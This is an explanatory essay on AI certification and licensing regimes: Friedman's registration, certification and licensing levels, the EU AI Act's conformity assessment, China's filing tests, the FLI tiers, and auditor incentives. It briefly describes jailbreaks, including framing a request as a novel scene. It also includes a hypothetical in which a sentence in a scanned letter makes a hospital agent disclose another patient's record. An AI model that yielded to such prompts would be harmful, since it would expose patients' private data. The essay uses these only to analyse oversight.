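# Whitelisting AI Systems: Certification, Built-in Behavioural Constraints and the Costs of Licensing

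## What a whitelist of AI systems is

A whitelist, also called an allowlist, is a list of approved things, and whoever keeps it refuses everything else. In computer security, for example, a company uses a whitelist when it lets staff install only the programs its IT department has checked. A blocklist does the opposite and admits everything except the items on it, as when a simple spam filter blocks only known senders of junk mail. In artificial intelligence, a whitelist regime lets a system run, or join a network, only after someone has certified it as safe.

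Blocklists and whitelists differ most clearly in how they treat a system that nobody has examined yet. A blocklist admits it until somebody notices harm and adds it to the list, while a whitelist excludes it, harmless or not, until somebody has examined it. Blocklists therefore lean towards false approval (admitting an unsafe system) and whitelists towards false refusal (keeping out a safe one). Societies already use both defaults. Most consumer goods go on sale without prior permission, and the authorities recall the dangerous ones, but a new medicine stays off the market until a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Advocates of approval for AI often make the comparison with the FDA.

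*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, sets out their reasons for wanting the stricter default. It covers "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Dangerous abilities can arise in these models without the developer expecting or detecting them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and other people can quickly acquire the model's abilities. A blocklist works only if somebody spots the danger in time and the product can then be recalled, and neither is assured for frontier models. The white paper acknowledges that the size of the risks is disputed, and the case for refusing by default weakens if they turn out to be small.

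### Models, weights and agents

Current AI models are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training produces the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

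A model's weights can change after release through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can give a model a new skill or manner. Developers also use it to create behavioural constraints, and other people can use it to remove them. A behavioural constraint is anything in or around a model that stops it doing certain things. Some constraints are refusals that the model has learned. Others are outside the model, such as a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its constraints, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

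An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by reading files, sending messages and operating other programs. A wrong answer from an agent can therefore lead to a wrong action. Agents also make it harder to say exactly what is on the list, because the same model weights can do different things with different tools and instructions. Anderljung and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, new prompting methods and programs built around a model can bring out abilities that pre-release tests missed.

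A product name is therefore a poor whitelist entry. Each entry has to be based on a certificate, a signed statement that a named version of a system met a stated standard for a stated use and period. The certifier examines the system and issues the certificate, and may be the developer, a private auditor or a state agency.

### Registration, certification and licensing

Writers on AI policy often fail to distinguish between registration, certification and licensing. The economist Milton Friedman separated them in a chapter on occupational licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He was writing about barbers, accountants and physicians, and he disliked most of the controls he described, but his three levels apply to AI with little change.

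Registration requires people in a trade to put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to sign. Friedman gives the example of taxi drivers who must display a number in the cab, so that a passenger robbed by the driver only has to remember the number to identify him. For an AI model, registration would mean that the developer tells an authority that the model exists and who is answerable for it. The authority would then know whom to contact after an accident, but it would have no power to stop the model's release.

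With certification, an agency vouches for a person's skill, but people without the certificate may still practise. In most American states in Friedman's day, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Likewise, a certified AI model would carry a mark, and uncertified models would stay on sale.

Licensing makes the permission compulsory. A person who practises medicine without a licence faces a fine or jail, however good the treatment. Under a licensing law for AI, releasing an unlicensed model would be an offence even if the model never caused harm.

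Friedman thought each step was harder to justify than the one before. He argued that private bodies could supply most certification, citing testing laboratories, the Good Housekeeping seal and department stores that vouch for what they sell. He granted that a private certifier may struggle to make money, because buyers who have paid for the information can pass it on for free. He took one argument for licensing seriously, which he called neighbourhood effects. For example, an incompetent physician may start an epidemic that harms people who never chose to be his patients. Friedman held that when only the patient is at risk, a certificate supplies all the information needed, and the patient should be free to ignore it.

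Friedman's test sorts AI systems fairly well. An agent that writes weak advertising copy hurts the firm that bought it, and a certificate or a few bad reviews will deal with the problem. A model that enables a non-expert to make a biological weapon, one of the dangers listed in *Frontier AI Regulation*, hurts strangers, and better information for the buyer doesn't protect them. Friedman's test therefore leaves a narrow case for licensing, though he would still have weighed the drawbacks against it. The first drawback he gave was that the trade would gain control of the rules. Producers care more about the rules of their own business than the scattered public does, and he expected them to press for registration to become certification and for certification to become licensing. Many states had already begun to reserve a growing range of work for certified accountants.

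A whitelist can belong to either of the upper two levels, certification or licensing, depending on who keeps it. If a private network admits only certified systems, the whitelist is a form of certification, because no law bans the other systems and a vendor the network rejects can sell elsewhere. But if every large buyer, cloud provider and app store adopts the same list, a rejected vendor has nowhere else to sell, and the certificate becomes a licence even though no legislature voted for one.

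### From liability to licensing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) set out a detailed early scheme for AI that deliberately stopped short of licensing. It proposed a US statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, that would set up an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban uncertified systems, and the pressure to seek certification would come from liability for damages.

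Anyone suing over harm from a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. Companies behind uncertified systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Their liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one company in the chain from developer to operator, and that company could then seek shares from the others. If every company behind a certified system was insolvent, the victim could claim from a fund the agency would run.

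To get a certificate, the developer would first test the system in a closed environment under the agency's rules, perhaps away from networked computers and any equipment that could move physical objects. This testing would be exempt from strict liability. The developer would then give the agency the complete source code, a description of the test environments and the results. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system against published standards. Scherer suggested that these standards cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings or safety procedures, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review. If a company further down the chain altered the product, a court would determine where it departed from the certified version.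 Companies before that point would keep their limited liability, and those after it would be strictly liable.

The scheme is attractive because uncertified systems stay legal while their prices come to reflect the harm they may do. But source code reveals little about a model whose behaviour is determined by its weights, and damages deter only if there is a solvent company to sue and money can repair the loss. Scherer acknowledged that a regime like the FDA's might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

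By 2023, heads of AI companies were among those calling for licensing. On 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences (quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a looser version from the same hearing, a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold, with internal and external testing before release. Friedman distinguishes licensing from registration, so this wording leaves open which was meant. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties at the hearing supported a federal agency. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval schemes for frontier AI, records that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate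 for a licensing regime.

Two members of that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then released a one-page framework, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates to 7 September. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To be licensed, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. This framework also covers registration and licensing in the same paragraph, but its conditions make it a licensing scheme. It did not become law. In 2025 the two senators proposed a bill that would fine developers $1 million for each day they deployed a very large model without clearance, as Nextgov's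 *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest argument of that year, and a more cautious one. They set out a ladder much like Friedman's: voluntary certification, then a supervisory authority that can publicise and fine breaches, then a licence, which can prevent breaches rather than punish them afterwards. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one at all. The case for a development licence is that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. There is a precedent in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights. Yet the white paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and judged that requiring it for the models of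 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to their risks. It also warned that a regulator without enough expertise of its own is prone to capture by the industry.

All these schemes rely on courts or officials to catch whoever ignores them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed enforcing the rules through hardware instead. Chips in data centres would run only programs certified as safe. The certificate would be a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification, and the hardware would check it before running the program. They compared this with drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. The chips would be one barrier among several. To stop a terrorist group from releasing an engineered virus, for example, DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs before operating.

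Tegmark and Omohundro meant this to control any powerful AI, including one still in its developer's hands. They also discussed the threat of leaked models, noting that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. Company policies can't control leaked copies, but a chip designed not to run them could. The scheme would greatly change what AI is, since they expected that the certified programs would generally not be neural networks, as every current language model is.

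### The chain from standard to withdrawal

An invented example helps show what a working regime needs. A network of twelve hospitals shares one system of patient records. Several vendors offer it AI agents that read a patient's record, draft the discharge letter and propose changes to medication, which a pharmacist approves or rejects. The network allows an agent to connect to the records only if it has a current certificate.

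Somebody must first write a standard that defines "safe" for this work. It might set a maximum rate of dosing errors, forbid the agent to disclose one patient's record in another's letter, and require the pharmacist to approve every change of medication. Without it, the certificate would reflect only the certifier's opinion. An examiner then tests a particular version of one vendor's agent, say version 3.1, against the standard. If it passes, the certifier signs a twelve-month certificate for version 3.1 that covers discharge letters and medication proposals on adult wards. The certificate does not cover children's wards or version 3.2.

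The certificate has no effect until an admission point checks it. Here, the admission point is gateway software in front of the patient records, but elsewhere it might be a chip, a cloud service or a website. The gateway has to establish that the certificate is genuine and that the agent presenting it is version 3.1, not a copy that the vendor has since fine-tuned. One technique for this is attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic report of the software it is running.

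Suppose that in the fifth month a nurse finds that a certain sentence in a scanned referral letter makes the agent reveal another patient's history. The examination missed this jailbreak, so the certificate was a false approval. The certifier needs the power to withdraw it, the gateway has to be updated quickly, and the wards need another way to write their letters that evening. Relying on nurses to find such faults by chance is a poor plan. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter risk assessment on deployed models regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update.

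The earlier proposals emphasised different parts of this chain. Scherer described the standard, the examination and the certificate, but no admission point, so a court would ask which version was running only after someone had been harmed. Tegmark and Omohundro focused mostly on the admission point. The hospital network needs every part, and even then it can shut out a safer agent. If a small vendor has an agent safer than version 3.1 but can't afford the examination, the gateway will correctly refuse it under the rule every time, and the hospitals will have no incident to report.

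## How a system earns a certificate

### Deciding what to certify

A certifier can examine an AI model, a finished product that uses the model, one deployment of that product, or the company behind it. The choice determines what evidence the applicant must supply and what a pass means. In the hospital example, the vendor has probably built its agent on a language model from a larger developer. A model certificate would cover the weights and the refusals trained into them. A product certificate would cover version 3.1 of the agent, including its instructions, tools and filters. A deployment certificate would add the hospital's arrangements, such as the pharmacist who approves each change of medication. A company certificate would cover how the developer tests its models, guards their weights and handles incidents.

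Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for focusing on the company. They would apply special rules to any developer whose yearly spending on advanced AI research passes a threshold, for example $1 billion. They leave open how strict the rules should be. The rules could range from disclosure duties to operating licences like those for nuclear plants.

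Their case starts with the difficulty of defining a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gains much of its ability by computing for longer after a user asks a question. The company also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A regulator who counts training operations also has to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing that produced synthetic training data. Because developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, it is hard to say when an altered model becomes a new one that must be examined again.

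Examining models one at a time would miss some dangers. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret from a foreign government, or hire a saboteur. Two models can also be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. An examiner who tested them separately might pass both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. Once a drug is sold, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Widely used AI systems resemble the bank's products, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and the developer has to keep watching for them.

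They are equally wary of regulating AI by how it is used. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. They read the bill as possibly requiring an assessment from an employer who used a language model to draft a job advertisement.

A company's obvious way to avoid a company-based rule is to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bankruptcy and banking law already have ways of disregarding such structures, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be easy to spot. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold, and they admit that they have no very good answer to how the law should treat those companies.

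A whitelist adds another difficulty, because an admission point such as the hospital's gateway has to decide whether to admit a particular system. A vendor's good management does not establish that version 3.1 gets doses right, since well-run companies also ship faulty products. A hospital software vendor is also unlikely to spend anything near $1 billion a year on AI research, so under the illustrative threshold nobody would examine it. A check on the company therefore works better as one condition of a product certificate than as a substitute for it.

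### Outside assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines the two checks for "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device or toy, if a product law listed in Annex I requires outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act calls the check on these requirements a conformity assessment.

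Where the Act requires an outside examiner, that examiner is a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) first applies to a notified body of its choice. The provider submits technical documentation for the system and describes its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and monitoring. It must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several and keep the most lenient answer.

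The notified body begins with the documents. Where its task requires it, it gets full access to the data sets that the provider used for training, validation and testing. It may demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for the request. Scherer's agency, by contrast, would have received the complete source code with the application. The European sequence protects trade secrets, but it lets a notified body certify a system without ever having direct access to the model. The certificate then depends heavily on how candid and thorough the provider's documentation is.

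If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate gives the provider's name, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions, and the data needed to identify the system. The notified body decides separately on the quality management system and audits it periodically afterwards. It must give detailed reasons for any refusal. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

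Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system and five for a regulated product, and the provider can renew it after a reassessment. The article also requires a way for providers to appeal against a notified body's decision, but it doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. Because software can change every few months while a certificate is valid, providers must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance.

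### Self-assessment and the later deadlines

Most providers of Annex III systems will never deal with a notified body, which is an outside examiner. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice assess themselves, a procedure called "internal control". Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, is the only Annex III use that can require a notified body. The provider of a biometric system may still choose self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards organisations write to accompany a law. If no such standards or official substitutes exist, the provider must use a notified body.

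*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, sets out a short self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that the way it developed and monitors the system matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. The evidence is much the same as for an outside assessment, but nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

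This is still licensing in Friedman's terms, because selling a high-risk system without a conformity assessment will be illegal. For most Annex III uses, though, the maker does the assessment itself. A company that makes a program for ranking job applicants can declare it compliant and sell it, and the authorities might not look at the file until someone complains. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies for the extra work.

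AI in a regulated product is assessed under that product's own law. If a medical device already needs review by a notified body, the same procedure covers its AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside review if it follows harmonised standards. To skip it for a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

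None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reasons are that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

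*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) helps explain why missing standards can hold up a law. It divides governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification, each more specific than the one before. If a law requires a system to be fair, for example, somebody has to define fairness, agree on how to test for it and build the tools before a certifier can reach a result that another certifier would reproduce. Under the original deadline, European examiners would have had the law but not the standards.

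The postponement matters more because older systems are largely exempt. If one unit of a system has lawfully reached the EU market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that type and model without certification, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but for other systems the exemption has no end date. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the rules apply and to put off major improvements afterwards.

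### Why general-purpose models need no certificate

The conformity assessment covers systems whose purpose makes them high-risk. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single purpose for an examiner to test, and the Act sets separate duties for these models. According to the National Law Review's summary, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and cybersecurity. The law presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or impact.

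These duties have applied since August 2025, but none requires an examiner's approval before release. The Commission can fine a provider or order a model off the market, which makes the arrangement closer to supervision than to licensing. Conformity assessment begins only when somebody builds the model into a high-risk system. If the model's developer also builds the system, and the system needs outside assessment under Annex III, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to notified bodies.

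This result is hard to reconcile with the narrow case for licensing that follows from Friedman's test. A program that ranks university applicants will need a conformity assessment, while a model that might help someone make a biological weapon can be sold without one, although its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The Act's drafters had a practical reason, since a product-safety examination needs an intended use, but a general-purpose model may cause harm through a use that nobody intended.

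### China's filing of public services

China examines generative AI when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers public chatbots. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore give its own staff a model without a filing, even if the same model would need one as a public chatbot.

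A provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and submits a security assessment that it has carried out itself or commissioned from an outside body. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, listed 31 risks, ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Assessors drew at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the system's answers had to be acceptable. The document formed the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025.

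TC260-003 also tested whether a model refused the right questions. Assessors drew at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse 95% or more. They drew another 300 from a bank of at least 500 that it should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5%. The second test limits how far a provider can improve its safety score by making the model refuse everything. European law sets no comparable figure, but a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass under the Chinese standard. The standard's list of risks also includes political speech that other countries would protect, so a service that passes has conformed to Chinese censorship rules as well as safety requirements.

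Despite the term "filing", the Chinese regime works as a licence and not as Friedman's registration, in which the authority has to accept every name. The Chinese regulator can decline a filing, and a provider that needs one cannot lawfully launch without it. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build on a model with an accepted filing can use a simpler local registration.

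### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Chinese threshold depends on who can use a service, and the European one mainly on what it is for. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded, proposes sorting systems by their abilities instead. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, strongly general if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones the developer did not train it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

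A system with none of these properties is in tier 0 and faces no requirements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does nothing else, is in tier 1. Before such a system could be released in a country, the national authorities would have to audit its safety, including by trying to break it with and without access to its inner workings. OpenAI's o3, which the institute rates as general and intelligent but not autonomous, is in tier 2. Its developer would have to register the training with the authorities and, before release, submit an assessment that quantifies the risk of major harm. The authorities would approve the system only if that risk was low enough.

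Tier 3 covers systems with all three properties. The national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and the developer would need a formal proof that the system meets its specification. The specification would include resistance to misuse and a kill-switch that nobody can remove. Tier 4 would prohibit any system that used more than 10²⁷ operations in training or more than 10²⁰ operations per second when running, until governments agreed to lift the cap.

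These requirements rise with the possible damage, and they apply to general-purpose models before release. But the tier depends on autonomy, which a customer can change. Suppose the hospital agent runs on a model as capable as o3. It arguably belongs in tier 2 while a pharmacist approves every change of medication. If the hospital removes that step, the agent moves towards tier 3, even though its weights haven't changed. The vendor would then need a kind of proof that nobody has produced for a large neural network. Until somebody does, tier 3 amounts to a ban, which the word "certification" somewhat obscures.

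### A score for each deployment

Certifying each deployment separately provides a check on how an AI system is used, much as a pharmacist does for medicines. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes an AI Deployment Authorisation Score for this purpose. The applicant describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the technical means of stopping it and the intended use. The certifier judges these together under the policy for a particular jurisdiction and field, such as healthcare in Europe.

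The applicant supplies model documentation, attack-test findings, data records, monitoring plans and legal declarations. A cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, identifies each item. Before any scoring, the software checks that all the required evidence is present. If something is missing, the application fails or goes to a human reviewer, depending on the policy. The deployment then receives five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval:

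- Risk covers the likelihood and severity of harm.
- Alignment covers how well the system's behaviour matches human goals, professional norms and the law.
- Externality covers effects on third parties, such as discrimination.
- Control covers how reliably people can override the system or shut it down.
- Auditability covers how completely its logs and records allow a later investigation.

In high-risk settings, every score must reach its threshold, so a good score on one dimension cannot make up for a bad one on another. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each confidence interval must also exceed the threshold, so uncertainty counts against the applicant. Low-risk administrative uses may rely on a weighted average instead. The outcome is approval, denial, or approval with conditions, such as fuller logging or a human veto over the system's actions.

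The certificate contains the deployment's identity and scope, the policy version, the outcome, any conditions, an expiry date, the revocation status and a hash that links it to the full assessment record. Hospitals and insurers could query it automatically. An authority could suspend or revoke it after an incident or a change to the system. Saparning provides no appeal for an applicant who thinks a score is wrong.

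The decision rule is clear, but nobody yet knows how to produce the scores it depends on. Saparning defines Risk as expected harm and Externality as the size of third-party effects, so a higher number should mean a worse system, yet higher scores count in a system's favour under the rule. The scales would have to be reversed, and the proposal does not explain how. It also gives no method for turning attack-test findings into a score such as 84 out of 100, and it reports no trial. Two certifiers could score the same evidence differently and so reach different decisions under the same rule.

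### BSI's voluntary schemes

Companies can already buy more modest kinds of examination. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution, a certification body, announced on 14 October 2026.

The biometric scheme follows the EU's Annex VII procedure, including its review of both the documents and the quality management system. It is a pilot because BSI is still seeking designation as a notified body under the AI Act. Until BSI is designated, customers can use the scheme to prepare for conformity assessment but cannot get the legal certificate from it.

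A performance scheme tests finished applications that use large language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. These tests capture the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and filters, which a test of the underlying model would miss. The customer receives an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement, and decides whether the results are good enough.

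Under the risk-management scheme, BSI examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. It uses a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI also certifies companies' overall management of AI under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

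A buyer could easily mistake one of these for another. A hospital that sees the Mark of Trust on a vendor's website would learn that BSI approved how the vendor manages the product's risks. It would still need the performance results to find out how often the agent makes mistakes.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who decides | What a pass provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | A high-risk system and the provider's procedures | The provider | The provider's own declaration and the CE mark |
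| EU outside assessment | A high-risk system and the provider's procedures | A notified body | A certificate for up to four or five years |
| Chinese filing | A generative AI service open to the public | The internet regulator | Permission to launch |
| Future of Life Institute, tiers 1 to 3 | A system, according to its abilities | National authorities | Permission to release in that country |
| Deployment Authorisation Score | One deployment in one setting | A certifying authority | A signed, machine-readable certificate with an expiry date |
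| BSI performance scheme | A finished language-model application | BSI measures, the customer judges | A report |

### The hospital agent under two schemes

Suppose the twelve hospitals are in the EU and the vendor launches version 3.1 after August 2028. The agent proposes changes to individual patients' medication, and European law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that a notified body must assess. That makes the agent high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body examines it for its stated purpose, which is work on adult wards with a pharmacist approving each change. If it passes, the vendor can sell it to any hospital in the EU. The hospitals must oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs, but they do not need their own certificates.

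Under the Deployment Authorisation Score, the vendor and the hospitals would go through twelve assessments, one for each hospital. Suppose the health authority sets every threshold at 80. Eleven hospitals receive 88 for Risk, 90 for Alignment, 84 for Externality, 91 for Control and 86 for Auditability, with intervals narrow enough to stay above 80, so the certifier approves all eleven. The twelfth uses the same agent but deletes its logs after a week, and receives 62 for Auditability. Its average is still 83, but approval depends on the lowest score, so the certifier denies approval. If the hospital then keeps its logs for longer and its Auditability score rises to 83, with an interval from 78 to 88, the certifier still denies approval because the interval extends below 80. The certifier needs more evidence to narrow it.

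The twelfth hospital would also be breaking European law, which requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But under the AI Act, an inspector would have to discover the breach after the agent was already running. The score would reveal it before the agent was used with patients, but would require eleven more assessments of mostly the same software.

The two schemes differ more sharply if the vendor sells a simpler agent that only drafts discharge letters. That agent probably isn't a medical device, and letter-writing is not among the uses in Annex III, so the AI Act would require no conformity assessment. No examiner would then have looked for the jailbreak that the nurse found, even though it was in the letter-writing function. A healthcare policy under Saparning's scheme could still require a certificate for every deployment that handles patient records.

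## Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

A certifier needs the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and the staff and money to examine everyone who applies. Four kinds of certifier are possible for AI, and each is short of at least one of these.

| Certifier | Knowledge | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The fullest, including failed tests and training data | Low, because refusing its own product costs it sales | High, because it tests its systems anyway |
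| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the developer shows it, plus experience of other clients | Weak if the client can switch to another auditor | Can grow with demand |
| An industry body | Good, if member companies lend it engineers | Free of any one company, but not of the industry | Depends on what members will pay |
| A state agency | Often limited by public salaries, though it may see classified information | Free of clients' fees, but open to political pressure and capture | Set by the legislature's budget |

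AI certification is too new to have a track record, so the best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories, websites and aircraft.

### How competition for clients lowers standards

Suppose two private firms examine AI agents for the twelve hospitals. The strict firm runs 5,000 test letters, takes two months and fails a third of its applicants. The lenient firm runs 200, takes a week and passes nearly everyone. A vendor that suspects a fault in its agent will prefer the lenient firm, and so may an honest vendor in a hurry. The hospitals' gateway makes the problem worse because it accepts any valid certificate, regardless of which firm issued it. Even without bribery, the strict firm loses business until it shortens its examination or closes.

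Hospitals can't easily tell whose certificates are reliable, because serious failures are rare and may come to light years after the examination. If they could, a certifying firm's reputation might protect it. The EU bars vendors from lodging the same application with two notified bodies, which stops a vendor from collecting several verdicts, but the vendor still picks its examiner at the start.

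### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

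The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. Despite these rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

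The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random and, for two years, randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also repeated a sample of these auditors' readings, without telling them.

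These repeats showed how unreliable the ordinary system was. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

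Because the plants received all the changes together, the trial can't show which mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, but two AI examiners who devise their own attacks may honestly reach different results, so a mismatch would not prove that either had cheated. Repeat checks would work best on tests with fixed questions and scoring, such as those drawn from the Chinese question banks, and worst on open-ended searches for jailbreaks.

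### Trust seals and industry bodies

Audits were mandatory for the plants in Gujarat. Where certification is voluntary, a lax certifier can also attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which a group of companies had helped found as an alternative to regulation by the US Federal Trade Commission. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year.

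Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. He used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with new email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). The gap remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

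A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

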